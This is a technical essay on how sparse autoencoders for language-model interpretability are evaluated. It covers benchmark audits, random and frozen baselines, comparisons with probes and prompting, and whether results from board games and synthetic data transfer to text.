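A score could be stable and distinguish between SAEs but still measure the wrong thing. The third test used SynthSAEBench, which generates activations from a known dictionary, so an SAE's true quality is also known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it, covering five designs and seven L0 values, and built synthetic versions of three of the tests. For example, a sparse probing question became "is feature 1,347 active?" The table shows the rank correlation between each score and how well the SAEs' directions match the true ones.

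| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks true quality fairly well, but SAEs of different quality can all score near the maximum. With 16 latents, accuracy on the single-feature questions was above 99% for nearly every trained SAE, although the match between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

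TPP at its standard setting has almost no correlation with true quality. Oddly, the correlation was higher (0.42) when the questions concerned features so rare that the SAEs had no latents for them.

SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, but in Chanin's test it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The perfect SAE's latents were 4,096 of the true features and were active exactly when those features were. It probably ranked low because it needs only one latent for a feature, so switching off ten removes nine that have nothing to do with the bias. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents loses less. The same reasoning would also explain why the correlation turns negative as the number of latents grows.

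The SCR result also depends on the synthetic data. Across three variations of the dataset, the correlation for trained SAEs ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though these figures are rough because each variation had only five trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

He could not run this test on automated interpretation or RAVEL. A synthetic feature is a direction with a number, so it has no text for a judge to read and no meaning to describe. RAVEL needs a language model that states facts, and the synthetic data don't come from one. Both scores have passed the tests for noise and for improvement during training, but nobody has compared them with true features.

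### Scores that ignore the directions

Chanin took another published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled the decoder's directions, so that every latent activated at the right times but had another latent's direction. He also built an SAE with random weights and the same L0.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
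| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three scores did not change when Chanin shuffled the directions, because they don't use the decoder. They measure how well latents work as detectors, which doesn't depend on their directions. Researchers who want to steer a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations therefore can't use these scores to check whether the direction is right.

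This means Chanin's advice has a drawback. SCR and TPP are two of the three scores that depend on the directions, so without them only RAVEL and the reconstruction measures could reveal an SAE with good detectors but bad directions.

The last column also gives a baseline for each score. An SAE with random weights reaches an accuracy of 0.74 on sparse probing, so that score is no evidence that an SAE has learned anything. For automated interpretation, the random SAE scored about what a judge would get by always answering "inactive".

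### Freezing parts of an SAE

Korznikov and colleagues used a subtler control. Instead of making the whole SAE random, they froze one part at its random starting values and trained the rest as usual. If a score measures what an SAE has learned, they argue, it should drop sharply. They used three versions:

- *Frozen decoder.* The directions are random and never change. The encoder can still learn when to activate each latent.
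- *Frozen encoder.* Each latent responds to a random combination of the numbers in the activation. Training can change only the threshold at which it becomes active and its direction.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has moved too far.

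According to the abstract, these baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs on automated interpretation, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing facts in RAVEL. The table gives detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
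|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing figure in the abstract comes from the frozen decoder and the RAVEL figure from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder baseline does well on probing, but probing doesn't use the decoder, and the encoder was still trained. On RAVEL, which does use the decoder, this baseline is far behind the trained SAE.

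The frozen encoder is the better control for probing and interpretation, and it does worse on both. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretation, on a test where guessing gives 0.5, though that is still surprisingly many for latents that respond to random combinations.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B. There the trained SAEs scored 0.51–0.53 on RAVEL and the frozen ones 0.48–0.52. But a method that changes nothing scores about 0.50, so the trained SAEs were barely editing anything, and it is unsurprising that the baselines scored about as well. Over all settings, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for most of these results, though many of the gaps are small.

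### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen version is the most striking of the three because it comes close to the trained SAE on interpretation and equals it on RAVEL. How much this result matters depends on whether the version's directions are still essentially random.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that they are. In an ordinary training run, they found that explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to where they started. They also prove that, for any given feature, the chance that one of the 73,728 latents starts close enough to reach the feature's exact direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

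The bound is correct, but it only rules out an exact match. Let f be a feature's direction and r a latent's random starting direction, both of length one. In 2,304 dimensions the two are almost perpendicular. Training can move the latent to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, as the rule requires, and about 0.6 with f. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest one to f would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A latent that obeys the rule can therefore point towards a feature far more than any random direction would.

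Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, which show how the results change when less learning is allowed. The last row below gives the results for the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Share of squared length free to learn | Explained variance | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
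| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The learned part of each direction makes a large difference even when it is only a tenth of the squared length. RAVEL scores fall slowly as the limit on learning tightens, then drop when learning stops completely, which suggests that this small part accounted for most of the score. Chanin's SAE with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored far below the original on RAVEL.

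So an SAE with a soft-frozen decoder is better described as constrained than as random. But if an SAE with mostly random directions gets the same score as one that could learn them freely, the score can't show that the freely trained SAE found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

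Another control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. Heap and colleagues found that interpretation scores overlapped between trained and random transformers. In the largest Pythia model, this overlap held for several kinds of randomness, including the model's actual weights before training and random weights scaled to match the trained ones.

The scores did fall to nearly chance in one condition, where Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that "cat" no longer had a consistent representation. Evidently, an SAE on a random transformer has interpretable latents because each token normally enters the network as the same vector every time.

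A random network doesn't destroy this structure. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z lists their strengths, most of them zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the strengths in z have not, so an SAE can recover z from the output much as it could from the input. Real layers are more complicated, but in small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with nonlinear layers also kept the sparse structure and may have strengthened it.

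Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B with more of the SAEBench scores. SAEs on the trained model were clearly better at sparse probing and SCR but only slightly better on automated interpretation. On TPP, the SAEs on the random model scored higher. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because the probes on the random model were less accurate. Still, ordinary linear probes answered 84% of the sparse probing questions correctly on the random model and 94% on the trained one, so most of what these questions test is already in the words.

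Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They suggest that the board-game scores separated trained networks from random ones because a chess concept, such as a fork, need not be rare. Useful concepts in language are rare and often tied to particular words, so sparse structure in the text already lines up with meaning.

### Interpretable latents that miss cases

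Automated interpretation can also fail to detect that a latent misses many instances of its concept. The judge sees texts that activate the latent alongside random texts, which seldom contain the concept. Suppose a latent for harmful requests is active on only half of them. The test will rarely include requests from the other half, so the latent can still get a perfect score.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent activates on texts similar to ones that activate it. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. They didn't give the model a written description of the latent, because a vague one would have led it to write texts unlike the examples.

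In an SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had an interpretation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, people compared 62 that did not activate a latent with the original examples. They rated 79% of these texts as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the latent.

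The true share is probably higher than 6%. Tian and colleagues dropped about 79% of the latents they sampled, because those latents were active too rarely or needed a longer stretch of text, and they suspect that the remaining ones were simpler than average. They also found that wider SAEs had less sensitive latents on average, while interpretation scores tend to rise with width. A researcher who chose the widest SAE for its interpretation score would therefore get latents that miss more cases.

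### Judging SAEs by what they are good for

Many researchers have concluded that it is better to judge SAEs by whether they help with a task more than the simplest method that could do the same job, rather than by proxy scores. Three studies from 2025 made this case, and Chanin summarises their results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents and found that they did worse than plain logistic regression. This held when labelled examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data, which are the conditions where one would expect a good dictionary of concepts to help most. The 113 datasets of sae-probes come from this work.

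*AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues, compared ways of steering a model's output towards a concept. SAE latents did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than a difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached similar conclusions on a classification task related to safety, and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

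SAEBench provides similar evidence. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, but they kept those tasks to compare SAEs with each other.

Later work has changed the picture for steering somewhat. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared their SAEBench interpretation scores with their AxBench steering scores. For the steering scores, a language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 for whether it contained the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean,

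3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. This punishes steering that gets the concept into the text by ruining the text.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and had disappeared by an L0 of 520.

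Wang and colleagues suspected that SAE steering had performed poorly partly because of the choice of latents, since many latents have little effect on the output. They amplified one latent at a time and measured how much the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens changed. Steering with the latents that caused the largest changes raised the steering score by about 53% over the best earlier way of choosing latents. Some of the poor results for SAE steering may therefore come from badly chosen latents. But the 53% gain is over another way of choosing latents, so it doesn't show that SAEs now steer better than a prompt.

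For the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero, so the latents that are best for changing a model's behavior are apparently not the easiest to describe.

### Usefulness and truth

These comparisons are hard to game, and they measure what matters to someone with a practical task. But they are only indirect evidence about whether an SAE has found the model's features.

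An SAE could find real features and still do worse than a probe trained with labels. Everything in Chanin's perfect SAE is correct, but it contains only 4,096 of the 16,384 true features. On a question about any of the other 12,288, the probe would easily beat it. Logistic regression can use every direction in the activation and is trained on labels for the question, while an SAE's dictionary is fixed before the question is chosen.

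A method can also score well on these benchmarks without finding the model's true features. Prompting steers a model very well without revealing anything about its features. The soft-frozen SAE, whose directions are mostly random, edits facts as well as the trained SAE. A logistic regression that classifies texts perfectly may be relying on a few telltale words.

The negative results are still some evidence that SAEs don't recover the concepts a model computes with, since we would expect those concepts to help when labels are scarce or noisy. A poor choice of latents or too small a dictionary could explain one loss, but that explanation becomes less convincing with each new task where SAEs give no advantage.

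The comparisons so far are also somewhat unfair to SAEs, because each starts from a concept the researchers already had in mind. SAEs can also be used to look for concepts nobody has thought to label, which logistic regression can't do because it needs labels.

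## What carries over from games and synthetic data to open-ended text

Benchmarks on text are noisy, and nobody can check them against a language model's true features. Researchers do know the answers in games and synthetic data, but a result about Othello or artificial vectors supports a conclusion about text only with further assumptions. Those assumptions depend on whether the method failed or succeeded.

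### The failure argument and the success argument

The *failure argument* is that a method that can't pass an easy test won't work on text:

1. The method does badly in a setting where researchers know the answers.
2. The fault lies with the method, not with the answer key or a poor choice of training settings.
3. The setting is no harder than text in any respect that matters to the method.
4. So the method will do badly on text.

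The *success argument* is for choosing between methods:

1. Method A scores higher than method B where researchers know the answers.
2. The score measures how well a method finds the features.
3. Text also has whatever gave A its advantage, and has nothing that outweighs it.
4. So A will do better than B on text.

A method's failure on games or synthetic data suggests it will also fail on open-ended text only if the test is easier than text, whereas for a success to carry over, the test has to resemble text. These requirements often conflict. For example, removing the correlations from synthetic data usually makes a failure more worrying but a success less informative, because the data becomes both easier to interpret and less like text.

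Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, a large synthetic benchmark in which every feature is a single direction, as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume. They justify the benchmark by arguing that SAE designs that fail on it, even though this assumption holds, "have little hope on real LLMs". They also conclude that SAEs are limited by their design and training rather than by the assumption that features are directions.

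The second conclusion is too strong. The results show that SAEs can perform poorly even when the assumption holds, so poor scores on text don't prove it false. The assumption could still be false for text, in which case SAEs would face that problem as well as their own shortcomings. The argument from SAE failures also applies only to the designs tested so far. Claude's modified SAE, for instance, later matched the linear probes' F1 score on the same data.

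### Dense features in Othello

Othello seems much easier than text. It has 60 tokens and fixed rules, and a short program can compute the board. Another simplification, mentioned by He, Ge and colleagues (2024) in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is that no token appears twice in a game. In text, a word such as "lead" can recur with a different meaning.

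They also found that Othello features are far denser than language features, meaning that many more are active at once. They trained a 6-layer Othello model with 128-dimensional activations, then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on the output of each attention layer and each layer of neurons. In some of the later layers, the average number of active latents (L0) came close to 128, the number of dimensions. For comparison, they cite a language model SAE that typically used 10–20 latents for 512-dimensional activations.

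This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a weak sparsity penalty would give a high L0 on almost any data. He and colleagues suspect they set the penalty too low, because reconstruction was nearly perfect and about 75% of the latents were never active. If about 256 latents were in use, an L0 of 128 means half of them were active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could fail on Othello and still work on text, because SAEs assume that few features are active at once. Each of Othello's 64 squares is empty or holds either the current player's disc or the opponent's, so exactly 64 of the 192 possible facts about squares are true in any given position. In SynthSAEBench, which uses synthetic data, only about 34 of 16,384 features, or 0.2%, are active in the average sample. If an SAE fails on Othello because too many features are active, then Othello is harder than text in a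 respect that matters, and the failure isn't evidence that SAEs will fail on text.

Chess provides a rough check on this explanation. A chessboard holds at most 32 pieces, so no more than about 4% of the 768 facts about pieces and squares are true at once. If density were the main obstacle, SAEs should do better on chess than on Othello, but their best coverage and board reconstruction are both lower on chess. The comparison is imperfect because common facts raise the baseline in Othello and the two models learned from very different games. Still, density alone probably doesn't explain why SAEs fall short of linear probes.

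Othello is also easier than text for SAEs in that the original Othello-GPT has enough dimensions to represent the whole board without superposition, the problem that SAEs are meant to solve. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states and needs only two dimensions, so the board fits into 128 of the model's 512 dimensions. If an SAE fails on Othello, density is therefore a more likely cause than superposition, while the reverse may well be true for text.

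A circuit-finding method that fails on a network with a known circuit can still do well on a language model. Swapping each connection in turn did worse than a random ranking on one such network, but did best of the compared methods on GPT-2.

### Do the same designs win on text?

The success argument implies a testable prediction, because SAEBench, the usual benchmark for SAEs on text, includes designs that had already been compared on board games. In the board-game study by Karvonen and colleagues, both p-annealed and Gated SAEs beat the standard design. It is less clear which of the two did better, because the researchers describe their coverage as comparable but also report clear improvements from p-annealing.

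On text, the SAEBench paper by Karvonen and colleagues ranks seven SAE designs by how much of the model's predictive performance their reconstructions preserve. At an L0 below 100, the order from best to worst is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealed and standard. Between 100 and 500, most designs perform about equally well, but p-annealed and standard SAEs still do worse. But p-annealed SAEs consistently do better than Gated ones on absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general one.

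| Design | Board games | Synthetic data | Text: predictions preserved, low L0 | Text: other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | no clear lead on chess | first in one study, last in another | 5th of 7 | best on five of the eight SAEBench scores |
| Gated | better than standard | no data | 4th of 7 | more absorption than p-annealed |
| p-annealed | level with Gated or better | no data | 6th of 7 | less absorption than Gated |
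| Standard | worst in the original study | mixed | 7th of 7 | worst on four scores |

Results on board games and text partly agree. In both settings, p-annealed and Gated SAEs generally beat the standard design, Gated SAEs are slightly better at preserving predictions, and p-annealed SAEs score better on whether latents match concepts. But almost any newer design beats the standard one, and choosing p-annealing for its board scores would have meant using the second-worst design for preserving predictions on text.

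The differences between SAE designs may also be too small to test. In a post on the SAEBench release, Karvonen and colleagues say that p-annealed, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs are often difficult to tell apart on their metrics. If the benchmark can't separate two designs, it can't show whether their ranking from chess holds for language models.

Rankings on text can also change when the training changes. In the first version of SAEBench, standard SAEs had less absorption than the newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training of the standard SAEs, those SAEs had the most absorption. The researchers believe the earlier result was due to many latents that were never active. So when a design does better than others on a board game but worse on text, the cause may be how it was trained rather than the difference between games and language.

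### Agreement with a doubtful benchmark

Matryoshka SAEs are the best evidence for the view that results on synthetic data carry over to language models. In the study by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, they lead on SynthSAEBench, which uses synthetic data. They also lead on SAEBench, which uses language models, and their reconstruction is mediocre on both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list four more patterns shared by the two settings, such as BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performing about equally well, and conclude that results on their benchmark transfer to language models.

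The strength of this agreement as evidence depends on how reliable SAEBench's scores are. Matryoshka SAEs lead on five scores: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. He left out absorption because it is meant to diagnose one fault, and he couldn't compare RAVEL with true features. That leaves sparse probing, where SAEBench finds only small differences between designs.

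Sparse probing tracked true quality in Chanin's audit, but he showed this on SynthSAEBench. It would be circular to use SynthSAEBench to show that a text benchmark works, and then cite agreement with that benchmark as evidence that SynthSAEBench resembles text.

The agreement could also be luck. Only four designs (standard, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) were in both comparisons, so the same one would come first in both a quarter of the time even if the rankings were unrelated. A shared winner can therefore raise the odds of a real connection by a factor of four at most. The other four patterns are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers already knew about them when they designed the synthetic data. A prediction about something new would be stronger evidence. The closest thing to one is Claude's improved SAE, which had mixed results in its first trials on language models.

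Matryoshka SAEs do well in both settings, plausibly because both contain hierarchies of general and specific features, which these SAEs are designed to handle. This supports using them where such hierarchies matter, but not trusting the whole ranking. Their lead on SCR also disappears on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model.

### What text lacks

Researchers can list every fact about a board game position, but they can't do this for even a short text. "The bank raised its rates again, to nobody's surprise" is about finance, is in the past tense, refers to an earlier event and sounds slightly weary, and a reader could add more to this list. Without a complete list, researchers can't measure how much of a text's content an SAE has captured, as board reconstruction does for games. Most latents also go untested. SAEBench has 35 sparse probing questions, so with one latent per question it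 examines at most 35 of an SAE's 65,000 latents, or about 0.05%.

Text also has no single agreed vocabulary of concepts. Chess players agree on what a knight is, but "Could you close the window?" is grammatically a question and is used as a request. An SAE might have a latent for either, both or neither. In Othello, researchers started with the wrong vocabulary, black and white instead of mine and yours, and could fix it by adding whose turn it was. Text may have a great many reasonable vocabularies, and researchers have no game rules to help them guess which one a model uses.

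Code can label a chess position without error, but a person or another model has to decide whether a remark is sarcastic. Small labelling errors can greatly distort a latent's score when the concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 remarks are sarcastic, and a judge labels 99% of both the sarcastic and the sincere ones correctly. The judge then labels 99 sarcastic remarks and 99 sincere ones as sarcastic. Measured against these labels, a latent that detects sarcasm perfectly has a precision of 0.99 but a recall of only 99/198, or 0.50, for an F1 of 0.66. If the concept were present in a quarter of the examples, roughly as often as a typical disc in Othello, a perfect latent would have an F1 of 0.98 against the same judge's labels.

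Finally, text doesn't always determine the facts it describes. The moves of an Othello game determine the board, but a reader of "Anna told Maria that she had passed" can't tell from the sentence who passed. A model might represent Anna, Maria, both possibilities or nothing definite, and researchers have no correct answer to score it against. The Othello models trained on two games at once had a small version of this problem because one list of moves could fit two boards, but researchers could compute both boards.

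### Features that are not single directions

Most of these tests assume that each feature is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that this may not hold for all concepts. They cite *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), in which Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

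In an idealised version, day k (with Monday as 0) lies at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, a linear probe can identify Monday perfectly. Along the direction that points to Monday, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero, so any threshold between 0.62 and 1 picks out Monday. Seven such probes, one for each day, would all be perfectly accurate without revealing that the days form a circle.

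An SAE could describe the circle in at least two ways, both of which reconstruct the days exactly. It could have seven latents, one for each day, or three latents with directions 120 degrees apart, since adding positive amounts of two neighbouring directions can reach any point between them. In the three-latent dictionary, each latent is active on four or five days, so the dictionary would score low on a test for one latent per day. The model uses the circle to count forward, but neither dictionary contains the circle as a single unit.

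This is mainly a problem for the success argument. A method that performs best when every feature is a direction may have no advantage when features are circles, and a method designed to find whole shapes could score poorly on a benchmark that scores one direction at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add more complex shapes to their generator, but expect that scoring SAEs on them will be difficult. They also suggest building synthetic data under several theories of how models represent concepts, and checking which data make SAEs behave most as they do on language models. Researchers would then use the comparison with text to learn about representations, instead of assuming their form in advance.

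### Features that depend on time and context

SAEs also treat each activation separately, as if the order of the tokens did not matter. Lubana and colleagues criticise this assumption in *Priors in Time*, because a language model's activations depend heavily on what came earlier in the text. In a detective story, for instance, "the butler" may bring to mind a servant at the start and a murderer by the end. The number of things to track can also grow as a story goes on.

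SynthSAEBench can't test how well a method handles features that depend on earlier text, because it draws every sample independently.

Board games are more realistic in this respect. A disc on D5 can stay in place and still switch between "mine" and "yours" every turn. He et al. also found that features were active more often as the game went on and the board became more complex. This is awkward for a TopK SAE, which uses the same number of latents for every input. The board has 5 discs after the first move and up to 64 at the end, so a number of latents that suits the middle of the game will be too high at the start and too low at the end.

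The main board-game scores avoid some of this difficulty because Karvonen and colleagues used only activations from just before White's moves. That was sensible for chess, but a story has no regular point where the perspective is fixed and the situation is fully defined. Good results on these chess positions therefore don't show that an SAE can track a feature as the context changes.

### Random models and random SAEs

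Control experiments seem to support the board scores more than the text benchmarks. Board reconstruction on chess falls from 0.85 to 0.01 with the random control. On automated interpretability for text, Korznikov and colleagues report 0.87 for random baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs.

But these controls randomise different things. In the board-game control, a complete SAE is trained on a chess model with random weights, so a large drop in the score shows that it depends on something the chess model learned. Korznikov and colleagues keep the trained language model and hold part of the SAE at or near its random starting values. A small drop there suggests that the score depends little on training that part of the SAE. Both results could hold for the same score if a trained model represented a concept so clearly that even a heavily constrained SAE could detect it.

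The scales differ too. Board reconstruction can fall almost to zero, whereas guessing gives 0.50 on the version of automated interpretability that Korznikov and colleagues used. Their baseline scores 0.37 above guessing and the trained SAE scores 0.40 above it, so the baseline keeps about 92% of the SAE's margin. This is still a small drop, but since scores can't realistically go below 0.50, the test could never have shown a fall as large as the one on chess.

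A fairer comparison would randomise the same component, either the model or the SAE, in both settings. When Karvonen and colleagues randomised a language model instead of the SAE, most SAEBench scores were also significantly lower, though they caution that the metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. The board scores separate trained from random models more sharply than automated interpretability does, but much of the apparent contrast with Korznikov and colleagues comes from comparing an experiment that randomised the model with one that randomised the SAE.

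The board scores would probably look less impressive beside those of an SAE with part of it frozen at random values. Coverage and board reconstruction depend only on when each latent is active, so shuffling the decoder's directions after training would change neither score. Freezing the decoder might therefore lower them only slightly. Freezing the encoder would be a harder test, because the SAE could no longer learn which patterns activate its latents. If such an SAE still reconstructed most of the chess board, the 0.85 reconstruction score would be evidence that the model represents the board clearly, but not that the SAE had learned to find its features.
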